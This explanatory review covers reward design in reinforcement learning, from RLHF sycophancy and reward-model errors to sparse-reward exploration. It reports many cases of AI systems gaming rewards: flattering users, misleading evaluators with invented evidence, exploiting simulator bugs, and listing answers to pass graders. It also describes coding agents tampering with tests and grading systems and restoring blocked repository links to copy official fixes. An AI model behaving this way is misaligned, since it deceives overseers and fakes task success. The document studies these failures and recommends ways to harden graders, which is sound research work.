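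Feedback from ordinary users contributed to the best-known failure of this kind. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

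Before release, automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But the trial measured approval, so it couldn't show that the model had become too good at winning approval. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it relied on the users' response and released the update.

### Do models learn to persuade evaluators of wrong answers?

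Training on human approval may also make wrong answers harder to detect, which is more worrying than flattery because flattery is fairly easy to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They approved more answers after the training, but the models were hardly more accurate. They also accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on the stories and 18.3 on the programs. The story model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programs had become harder to read.

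Much of this may come from faults in the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model for the story questions was never given the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The model answering the questions was given a story cut so short that the answer could not be worked out from it in about 87% of cases, so it too had little chance of learning to favour the truth.

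Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since human evaluators often lack full information too. The results therefore show what happens when a reward model can't check the facts, but give little evidence of how often ordinary training produces persuasive errors.

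### A reward that favours an accident

A reward can also favour a harmless detail that happens to accompany good behaviour. In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and the mentions became more frequent in successive models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

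During training, OpenAI had used a reward meant to encourage this personality's playful style. Nobody had intended it to reward goblins, but when the company compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures, the reward favoured the answers that contained them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or another model supplied the judgements behind that reward.

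The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As mentions of the creatures rose in Nerdy responses, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. OpenAI also used some of its models' outputs in later training, so the habit could carry over from one generation to the next. The company withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions. Goblins are easy to search for, but an equally accidental preference for a certain tone or style of argument might go unnoticed for much longer.

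### Why a well-fitting reward model can train a bad policy

Even if all the human judgements are correct, a reward model that predicts them well may still train the policy to give bad replies. Suppose a reward model scores ordinary replies exactly right, and none of them scores above 3. One reply in 1,000 contains invented references and deserves −5, but the model gives it 5. That is an error of 10 on one reply in 1,000, so the average error is 0.01. Reinforcement learning makes the overrated replies more common because they score highest. Once the policy produces nothing else, the average error is 10, although the reward model has not changed.

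Lukas Fluri and colleagues argued generally in 2024 that a sufficiently small error in the reward model guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error above zero, there are sets of training data on which a reward model can reach that error and still lead to a bad policy. The error that matters is on the behaviour the trained policy will produce, and the training data may contain almost none of that behaviour. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore judges a reward model by the policy it produces.

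Ackermann and colleagues show that unlimited data from the old policy would not be enough either. If the network can't represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit to that data will have its errors on replies the old policy rarely gives, which the new policy may give more often.

Christiano and colleagues saw the effect in the Atari game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the reward model had to estimate the value of situations for which it had received no feedback, and could overestimate it.

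A different problem arises when people judge a moment by what it will lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that the resulting policy can be very bad even when the reward model fits the comparisons as well as possible. In its example, an agent repeatedly leaves a starting state, receives a reward of −1 in a second state and a positive reward in a third. If the positive reward is 10 and the agent has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the start at each step, a round takes 12 steps on average and yields a total reward of 9, or 0.75 per step.

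People who judge states by their prospects will rate the second state highly, because the prize comes next. In this case the reward model scores it 7.5 points above the start. An agent trained on those scores stays in the second state forever and loses 1 at every step. The same scores would have been harmless as potentials in the shaping method of Ng, Harada and Russell, which rewards only changes in potential. When they are used directly as rewards, the agent receives the high score again at every step it waits.

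For these reasons, a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is a weak guide to how well it will train a policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best models, higher scores on the leading benchmark went with worse results after training. On a newer benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025), very low scores were some sign of poor results after training, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained similarly good policies. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy started from different base models or were trained on different kinds of prompt.

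Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still give all replies nearly the same score, which would leave the policy little to learn from. In the experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the spread of the scores predicted the gain from training well, while accuracy alone sometimes did not.

### What the remedies can fix

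Collecting more comparisons reduces random mistakes and gives the reward model more examples of rare behaviour, but it does not correct errors that evaluators share. Sharma and colleagues had five crowdworkers judge each pair of a persuasive falsehood and an explained correction. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Choosing different evaluators may do more. On invalid moral claims, the 26-point difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment is far larger than any overall preference for agreement in the table. The two projects also used different replies and instructions, so the evaluators may not account for the whole difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how a dataset treats valid and invalid claims, and reweighting it before training.

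Collecting fresh comparisons during training directly addresses the shift in the policy's behaviour. In the Pong experiment, the endless rallies appeared when feedback stopped early, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving it throughout training. For a large language model this is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead refit the reward model during training by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current output. If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write each of two replies, that comparison counts nine times as much. Their method beat standard RLHF on a summarising task and a chatbot task. But reweighting adds no information about kinds of reply that nobody has compared, and a few heavily weighted comparisons can make the estimate noisy.

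Another approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and distrust rewards on which they disagree. Christiano and colleagues averaged three models and asked people about the clips that divided them most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several ways of combining the scores are versions of one formula:

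$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Here $r$ is the score from each model, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the models, and $\beta$ sets how cautious the combined reward is. If two models score a reply 1 and 5, the combined reward with $\beta$ at 10 is 2.8, close to the average of 3. With $\beta$ at 1 it is 1.7, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 it is 1.07, close to the lower score. In RLHF, $\beta$ is also the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the most popular safeguard.

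The models may also disagree about a good but unusual reply, and caution then lowers its score. Partly for this reason, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the worst case is not always the right standard. An ensemble also doesn't help when its members make the same mistake. If evaluators liked flattery, every model trained on their choices may score it highly, and the formula returns that high score whatever the value of $\beta$.

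Developers can avoid much of the cost of human judgements by using a language model as the judge. The judge is often given a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should do, which makes the standard explicit and easy to change. Even a short instruction can help. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the Claude 2 reward model's input, the replies selected with it were consistently less sycophantic. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that the reward inherits the judge's blind spots and biases, which the policy can learn to exploit.

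Rubrics can introduce sycophancy through qualities that sound desirable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with rubrics that emphasised selected values, and again with rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The 2.95-point increase is modest, especially since the researchers chose values they expected to cause sycophancy, and they tested only one base model.

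The same researchers used an AI judge to measure sycophancy, but they had it decide whether the user's claim was valid before classifying the reply. On 299 examples that people had also labelled, the judge matched the majority human label 92% of the time. Assessing the claim separately gives the judge some protection against replies that merely sound supportive, if it can tell whether the claim is true.

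## Building simulators and automatic tests that give the reward

For some tasks, a program can check success without relying on anyone's judgement. A simulator can record whether one player sees another, and a test suite can run the code a model has written. The resulting score may be close to the intended objective, but the agent can earn it by any means the software allows, including ones its builders never considered.

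### Exploits in simulated worlds

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulator with movable boxes, ramps and walls. At each step the hiders gained 1 point if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. In an early version the playing area had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and back away indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Baker's team enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

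At first, play developed much as Baker and colleagues had hoped. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and by about 110 million, the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the area. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, so an agent on top of a box could grip it and move it too. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building. A designer who had stopped training when the hiders learned to lock the ramps would not have known that agents could ride boxes.

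In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a set of small battles in StarCraft II, a separate agent controls each unit in one army, and the game's built-in player controls the opposing army. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments that used no shaping rewards. Rewards rose as expected, but when the team watched the battles, they saw their agents running out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The built-in player, which was fairly good, then took over the agents' units and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

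*SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight version of the same benchmark, later reported another fault in the original. Changing the built-in player's difficulty, or removing that player altogether, did not affect the rewards. The enemy units were apparently following a single scripted order to advance on a point and attack, so researchers had been testing their agents against a much simpler opponent than the benchmark's description indicated.

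A simulator can also be a neural network. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained networks to predict what would happen next in the video game Doom, then trained an agent entirely on those predictions. The agent had to survive as long as possible while monsters threw fireballs. It found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing, or that made fireballs vanish as they formed. It could also read the prediction network's internal state, which gave it more to exploit than a player of the real game would have. When the predictions contained almost no randomness, agents usually got the full score of 2,100 time steps in the predicted game, but in the real game they did worse than an agent choosing actions at random, which averaged 210.

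Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the predictions more random, so that an agent could not rely on the same trick working every time. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of their work, reports an average of 1,092 steps in the real game after this change, well above the 750 required. Too much randomness made the imitation too hard to learn from, so they had to find the right amount by testing agents in the real game.

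Simulated walking tasks usually end an attempt when the robot's torso drops too low. Batra and colleagues deliberately removed this rule for their humanoid because they wanted to find as many ways of moving as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that a value near zero for both feet was impossible, but the robot fell over and pushed itself along with its hips instead of its feet, holding its torso and hands in the air. Dharna and colleagues mention no patch, though restoring the height limit would rule out this gait. The gait was a useful discovery for a search that rewarded variety, but it would be a failure for anyone who wanted a robot to walk.

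### How tests become rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The program, called a grader, typically gives a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. To grade code, it runs unit tests, which call the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected outputs.

Developers can make automatically graded tasks from real software projects. One method, which Alibaba's Qwen Team describes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), starts from a past change that fixed a reported bug and came with new tests. A program restores the project to its state before the fix, and the model receives the bug report. The new tests grade the model's fix, provided they fail on the faulty version and pass on the corrected one. When no tests exist, models can write them. For some of its tasks, the Qwen Team generated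 many candidate tests and kept those on which independently written solutions agreed most.

Passing the tests is still a proxy for correct code, because tests cover only some inputs. Suppose a function should return the absolute value of a number, and it is tested on 0, 3 and 10. Code that returns its input unchanged passes all three tests but is wrong for every negative number. Tests can also reject correct code. The Qwen Team found tests that checked something unrelated to the bug report, and others that treated a spelling mistake in the original code as the required output. A correct solution fails such tests, so training discourages it.

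The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as specified. This rules out a perfect universal grader, but not a proof that a particular program is correct. For most training tasks, incomplete tests and vague instructions are more immediate problems.

As in the graphics-processor project, a grader's mistakes matter most on hard tasks. If 1 of 1,000 attempts solves a task properly and 20 pass by a shortcut, about 95% of the attempts that training reinforces are shortcuts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses how average reward can then rise while correctness falls. *hacktrace* (2026) reports ten training runs with no penalty for hacking. In seven, the final model passed the visible tests on at least 90% of problems but the full set of tests on fewer than 2%. Two runs collapsed and passed nothing. The hacking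 did not appear in the remaining run, but its model passed the visible tests on only 8% of problems and the full set on none.

### Answers left within reach

A model can also pass good tests by finding the official fix in a project's version history, as the agents in *Maco-RL* did. For the model in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen Team took the standard precautions of removing later changes and the links to the project's online copy. As training continued, the agent began restoring the missing link or downloading the project's history by other means.

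The team could not cut off the internet, because agents needed it to install software and read documentation. Instead, it blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a term for network access, and told the agent why the command had failed. In training without this block, the agent learned to retrieve official fixes as it became more capable, so its benchmark score partly reflected copying. With the block, the average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130, which the team interprets as a growing ability to do long tasks.

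The team then read runs and concluded that the block had "effectively eliminated" the hacking. It did not report how many runs it read or how many hacks it found, and a rule that matches certain words can miss a hack that uses different ones. The comparison still shows that cleaning the environment once, before training, was not enough.

### Lists of answers in place of rules

Other graders are secure but check too little. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The grader checked only whether the answer gave every train the right label, so some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which passed without explaining anything. Others wrote something that looked like a rule but named particular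 cars.

To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and applied the same answer again. An answer that gives a rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but one that lists the old names fails. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks. Across all the models, there were 40 such shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

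Models trained without verifiable rewards took no shortcuts, but their comparison with models trained on such rewards is not clear-cut. One small model, GPT-5 nano, accounted for nearly three-quarters of all the shortcuts, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI's models were trained. Two Olmo 3 models, whose training is public, were trained with verifiable rewards and also took no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13.

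Helff and colleagues provided stronger evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, changing only the grader. With the original grader, the reward and the score after renaming the objects rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the other score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the grader renamed the objects before checking, the gap stayed close to zero. This was only one run of each kind on one type of puzzle, but the repair took few extra resources. Renaming works here because the researchers knew exactly which changes a correct answer should survive, but few software tasks offer such a simple test.

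### What a reward for the right decision leaves out

Checking is harder when a correct answer depends on an image. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. Their "outcome-only" reward depended on whether the model answered or refused, with small adjustments for length and repetition, but not on what the answer said. An "answer-aware" reward added credit for using the same words as a reference answer. A third version also gave credit for naming things in the image and deducted points for words that matched neither the image nor the reference. A larger model then judged how many responses were hacks, such as needless refusals or generic replies.

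| Model size (parameters) | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Answer-aware plus image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

These figures come from questions that were clearly harmless or clearly dangerous. Even there, the outcome-only reward favoured refusal. Refusing a dangerous question earned 3 and answering it cost 3, while for a harmless question the reward for answering and the penalty for refusing were both 1.5. If a model thinks a question has probability $p$ of being dangerous, refusing has the higher expected reward when

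$$3p - 1.5(1-p) > -3p + 1.5(1-p)$$

which means whenever $p$ is above one third. When Yao and colleagues added ambiguous questions, they gave 2 points for refusing one and only 0.5 for answering it, and the smallest model's hacking rate rose to 48.1%. They built in this bias deliberately. The high rates therefore show what a lopsided reward does, and say less about rewards that check only the final decision in an even-handed way.

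The answer-aware reward also changed the points for refusing and answering, but this moved the threshold on the clear questions only from 33% to 36%, so most of the improvement there probably came from the credit for matching the reference answer. Larger models hacked less under every reward, but outcome-only training made the 32-billion-parameter model's responses worse than before in 54.9% of comparisons, versus 26.4% under the answer-aware reward.

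Adding image keywords made hacking more common at every model size, because a model could name objects without using them to answer the question. On a separate chart-reading task, the researchers had a large model check whether answers were based on the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that extra evidence helps only when the check is reliable. That is plausible, but the task changed along with the checker. The same large model also both checked and judged the chart answers, so some of the small improvement may reflect its own preferences.

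### Hardening a grader

Taken together, these projects suggest a procedure for anyone building a grader:

1. Check the tasks. The Qwen Team had a model inspect each project and discard tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match them. Tasks that no attempt had solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a task that looks too hard may simply be broken. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same.

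2. Attack the grader before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing, which means feeding the grader many deliberately altered or wrong answers to see which it accepts. This can reveal, for instance, a grader that treats a printed message as proof that the code works.

3. Isolate the grader from the agent. The benchmark in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) rebuilds each program from its source code and ignores any finished version the agent leaves behind. The agent's code runs under an account that can't read the expected outputs or write the reward, and the grader stops all the agent's processes before calculating the score. Where a task rewards speed, the grader also supplies its own timing program.

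4. Hide some tests and vary the instances. Many official test suites are public, so an agent could store the expected outputs. *Multi-step SWE* adds altered versions whose outputs the agent has never seen, such as tests of Ethereum software with different account balances. Renaming the trains does the same job for logic puzzles.

5. Measure the intended result separately from the reward. If the true result is expensive to check, the designer can audit a sample. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* goes further and uses audited answers to correct the training itself, which reduced hacking and increased correctness in simple one-step decision problems.

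6. Read sample runs, especially successful ones, and repeat this throughout training. Foerster's team discovered the StarCraft handover only by watching battles that their reward curve counted as progress. The Qwen Team samples runs after each stage of training to look for new shortcuts.

This is worth doing early, because a model can carry hacking over to other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses number puzzles in which the researchers can measure true success separately from the reward. They trained models on example solutions and then with reinforcement learning, and tested them on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. One model's hacking rate on HumanEval rose from 4% before either stage of training to 41% after both. Some of the rise may have come from the examples, but another model's rate rose from 3% after the examples to 17% after reinforcement learning.

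### Whether checking becomes the bottleneck

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward will remain effective as agents improve, so developers must keep improving the grader alongside the agent. Checking a solution has traditionally been easier than producing one, but the Qwen Team thinks coding agents are reversing this. A good grader must be practical to run at scale, faithful to what the user wants and robust against an agent trying to pass. According to the team, most graders meet two of these three requirements. Unit tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they capture little of the user's intent. Language-model judges also scale well and capture more of the intent, but a stronger agent can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust but too slow.

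The team's own data give this some support. It reviewed runs of its Qwen-Turbo model after removing the known leaks. About 4% of runs still retrieved a ready-made solution, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all runs. In a later experiment the pass rate stayed high, but near the end of training the share of passes without a suspected shortcut fell sharply. Penalising flagged runs cut suspected hacks among final results from 28.57% to 0.56%, although the monitor that set the penalties also counted the hacks.

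But the review also suggests that hardening works. Only 47% of the runs that tampered with tests passed, and 41% of those that tampered with the wider grading system, so neither kind of tampering appeared to help. These are correlations, and agents may tamper more when a task is already going badly. The advantage from retrieving solutions could also partly reflect which tasks have solutions online.

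Better evidence comes from *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks. Agents had hours to look for weaknesses, and some attempted exploits took more than 30 steps. Attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as honest work on the same task. On 15 of the 20 tasks examined, at least one agent tried to cheat, but no run earned any reward through an exploit. This shows that careful graders can withstand capable agents, but not that they would withstand training, because the agents were only being tested and couldn't learn from thousands of failed attempts. Helff and colleagues' experiment does cover training, but only for 500 training steps and against one kind of shortcut.

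Security is therefore less likely to be a bottleneck than faithfulness. Developers can keep an agent away from the answers and the scoring program, though they may have to repair the barriers as the agent improves. They have no comparable way to write down everything a user wants from a large program.

The Qwen Team had language models write their own checks for whole coding projects built from a written description, then score the projects. The best of four judges, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the strongest of up to four candidate projects 70% of the time. Newer judges did better than older ones from the same family. More detailed instructions helped one judge, but an even longer set of rules made it worse. The team measured the judges against the projects' original unit tests, which are only a proxy for what users want.

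## Getting an agent to learn and act when reward is rare or absent

Critics of reward-driven agents make two complaints about motivation. The first is that an agent learns nothing without reward, because until some attempt succeeds, training provides no basis for preferring one action to another. Novelty bonuses, easier starting points and demonstrations address this complaint. The second is that an agent that has found reward only repeats the highest-reward routine it knows. This has led some researchers to drop task rewards altogether and build agents that seek variety or control.

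### When every attempt fails

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about a treasure hunter, became the standard example of a game with rare rewards. To score, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a gap by rope and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key. An agent that presses buttons at random nearly always dies before reaching it. The deep Q-network, which in 2015 matched or beat a human tester on many Atari games, averaged zero on Montezuma's Revenge. The problem is worse in longer games. According to Dharna and colleagues, an agent playing Pokémon Red may take tens of thousands of actions before it beats a gym leader and earns a significant reward, and it then has to work out which of those actions helped.

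Language models start with a great deal of knowledge, but they meet the same obstacle on hard problems. A common training method called GRPO scores each attempt at a problem relative to the others in its group, as in the graphics-processor project. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for an attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

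$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A lone success gets a large positive advantage. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from reward on that problem.

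If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, the probability that all eight fail is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. This falls to 53% with 64 attempts and 8% with 256, but 256 attempts take 32 times as much compute as eight. If the model solves the problem only once in 10,000 attempts, all 256 will still fail 97% of the time. Problems on which every attempt fails are common in practice. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the starting model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 mathematics training problems, or about 15%.

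### Paying for novelty

A novelty bonus gives the agent something to pursue before it finds the task's own reward. The simplest version counts visits to each state and shrinks the bonus with each visit. This works poorly with video, because the agent rarely sees the same image twice. Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2018, uses two networks instead of a count. One has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers. Its error is large on unfamiliar screens and falls as it trains on similar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus. Agents trained this way averaged about 8,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, more than the average human player.

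An exploration bonus that shrinks with each visit can leave an agent with no incentive to return to places it hasn't finished exploring. Suppose two corridors lead from a room, and the agent explores the start of one before moving to the other, using up the bonuses around the entrance. The first corridor may still lead somewhere new, but no bonus remains nearby to lead the agent back. Go-Explore, from Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached and how it got there. It picks a promising place, returns to it directly, and only then explores. The first version returned by reloading a saved state of the game. After exploration, it trained a policy to follow the best routes even when the game behaved slightly unpredictably. It averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. A physical robot can't reload a saved state, so a later version trained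 a policy to travel back instead.

A method's success in one game is only weak evidence that it will work in another. Irpan wrote in 2018 that researchers had proposed many methods for learning when reward is rare since the 1980s, but that he knew of none that worked consistently in every environment.

A novelty bonus is also a proxy, and agents hack it. In the standard thought experiment, an agent rewarded for unexpected images finds a television showing static and watches it for ever. Whidden's Pokémon agent did something similar. Whidden's program saved shrunken screenshots and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen was unlike all of them. This worked well at first, and the agent soon left the starting room. Outside, it stopped in a part of the first town with moving water, flowers and wandering characters. Their combinations kept producing new screens, which were easier to collect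 than those in the next town.

Whidden required a screen to differ more before it counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. Dharna and colleagues point out that changing the agent's input would also have solved the problem. If the input had recorded only that flowers were present, and not their exact shape and colour, the agent would have had nothing new to watch. But they warn that the agent might then have found another endless source of novelty in the simplified input.

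*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes more general defences. A network can learn to infer which action led from one observation to the next. Its features keep mainly what the agent can affect, so static doesn't affect a bonus computed from them. Alternatively, the agent can earn reward for improving its predictions instead of for their error. Static never becomes more predictable, so the agent stops earning reward for watching it.

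Another fault is harder to see on a training curve. Some programs rescale novelty within each batch of attempts, so the most novel attempt always gets a high score. Belikov notes that the agent's behaviour can then steadily narrow without any drop in the bonus, because rescaling magnifies whatever small differences remain. An unscaled count of the distinct places visited would reveal this.

### Starting closer to success

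A designer can make success less rare instead of rewarding the search. The Kangaroo agents described earlier learned to reach the joey only when some of their attempts began close to it. Similarly, a designer can give a language model most of a correct solution, reward it for finishing the rest, and then give it less and less. In two-player games, an agent that trains against copies of itself gets a curriculum automatically, because its opponent is equally strong and it wins about half the time. Dharna and colleagues recount that over 40 days of such training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that human players had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own.

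Demonstrations can let an agent skip the stage of random behaviour. Getting a diamond in Minecraft takes a person around ten minutes of gathering, crafting and mining, and an agent acting at random would almost never manage it. Researchers at OpenAI recorded a small set of games with the players' key presses and mouse movements, and trained a network to infer the actions from the video. They used this network to label the actions in a huge collection of Minecraft videos from the internet, trained an agent to imitate the players, and then continued training it with reinforcement learning.

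Imitation often helped, but it did not stop the agent from exploiting a glitch in the game. By clicking on an item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment, a player can make the item appear without crafting it. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it. The agent learned to do this with the crafting table, so it never had a real table on which to make a pickaxe. A version that had imitated only the first few minutes of play, when people reliably make tables and simple tools, avoided this problem. The researchers thought this was because it had stronger habits of crafting properly. If they are right, demonstrations of the specific steps an agent needs first may help more than a larger and more varied collection.

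### Problems a language model never solves

Methods published in 2026 tackle groups of attempts that all fail, which *LatentRevise* (2026) calls "zero-hit" problems. One approach is to give partial credit. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a language model judges each attempt and gives it the score

$$r_{\text{out}} + (1 - r_{\text{out}}) \times 0.5 \times \text{prog}$$

where $r_{\text{out}}$ is the judge's probability that the answer is correct and prog is its rating, from 0 to 1, of how far the attempt got. An attempt with a 10% chance of being right and a progress rating of 0.6 scores 0.37. One with the same chance and no progress scores 0.1, so the two no longer look alike to the training algorithm. A second version uses the answer key to check correctness and asks the judge only about progress, so a wrong answer can never earn more than half the reward for a right one.

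The researchers trained on the 1,758 problems that the starting model solved in at most three of eight attempts. On these problems, the score that relied entirely on the judge did worse than the plain answer key, although it had matched the key on the full set. This is discouraging because hard problems are where help is most needed. A judge is also likely to be least reliable on the hardest problems, and the progress rating is a form of shaping that lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

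*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) bases partial credit on a known solution. The reward rises from 0 to 1 as the model's reasoning reaches points along that solution, and stops rising when the reasoning departs from it. This relies less on a judge's opinion, but it could undervalue a correct solution that takes a different route.

Another option is to rewrite hard problems in easier formats. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) defines a hard problem as one the model fails in all of 64 attempts, and reports that ordinary training on such problems produced little or no improvement. Rewriting them raised accuracy, and after the model had trained on its successful answers, it also did better on the original versions. On a multiple-choice question with four options, however, a model that guesses will succeed at least once in 90% of groups of eight attempts,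 so rewards are frequent but many are for lucky guesses. The improvement on the original, open-ended problems is therefore better evidence of learning than the higher accuracy on the easier versions.

Cai and colleagues give the model a little outside knowledge. They let it attempt each problem up to 256 times to find which ones it solves rarely or never. They pick ten rarely solved and ten never-solved problems from near the edge of its ability, have a stronger model write worked solutions, and train on those 20 examples before starting reinforcement learning. Then they measure again and repeat, for three rounds in total. When unsolved problems are numerous, they also avoid training only on those, because most groups of attempts would contain no success.

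A simpler change is to score a failure as −1 instead of 0 and not subtract the group's average. If all eight answers in a group fail, training then makes each of them less likely. This raises the probability of other answers without showing which is right, so it depends on the model already having some chance of producing a correct one.

### Does training find anything the base model could not?

A dispute began in April 2025 over whether a model can already produce such answers before training, and whether reinforcement learning can ever go beyond them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but as $k$ rose into the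 tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model could solve only the first.

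A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue's team read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing code that passes a set of tests is close to impossible. The team also found that the base model could plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. They concluded that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but that the base model still limits what it can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend what it could solve.

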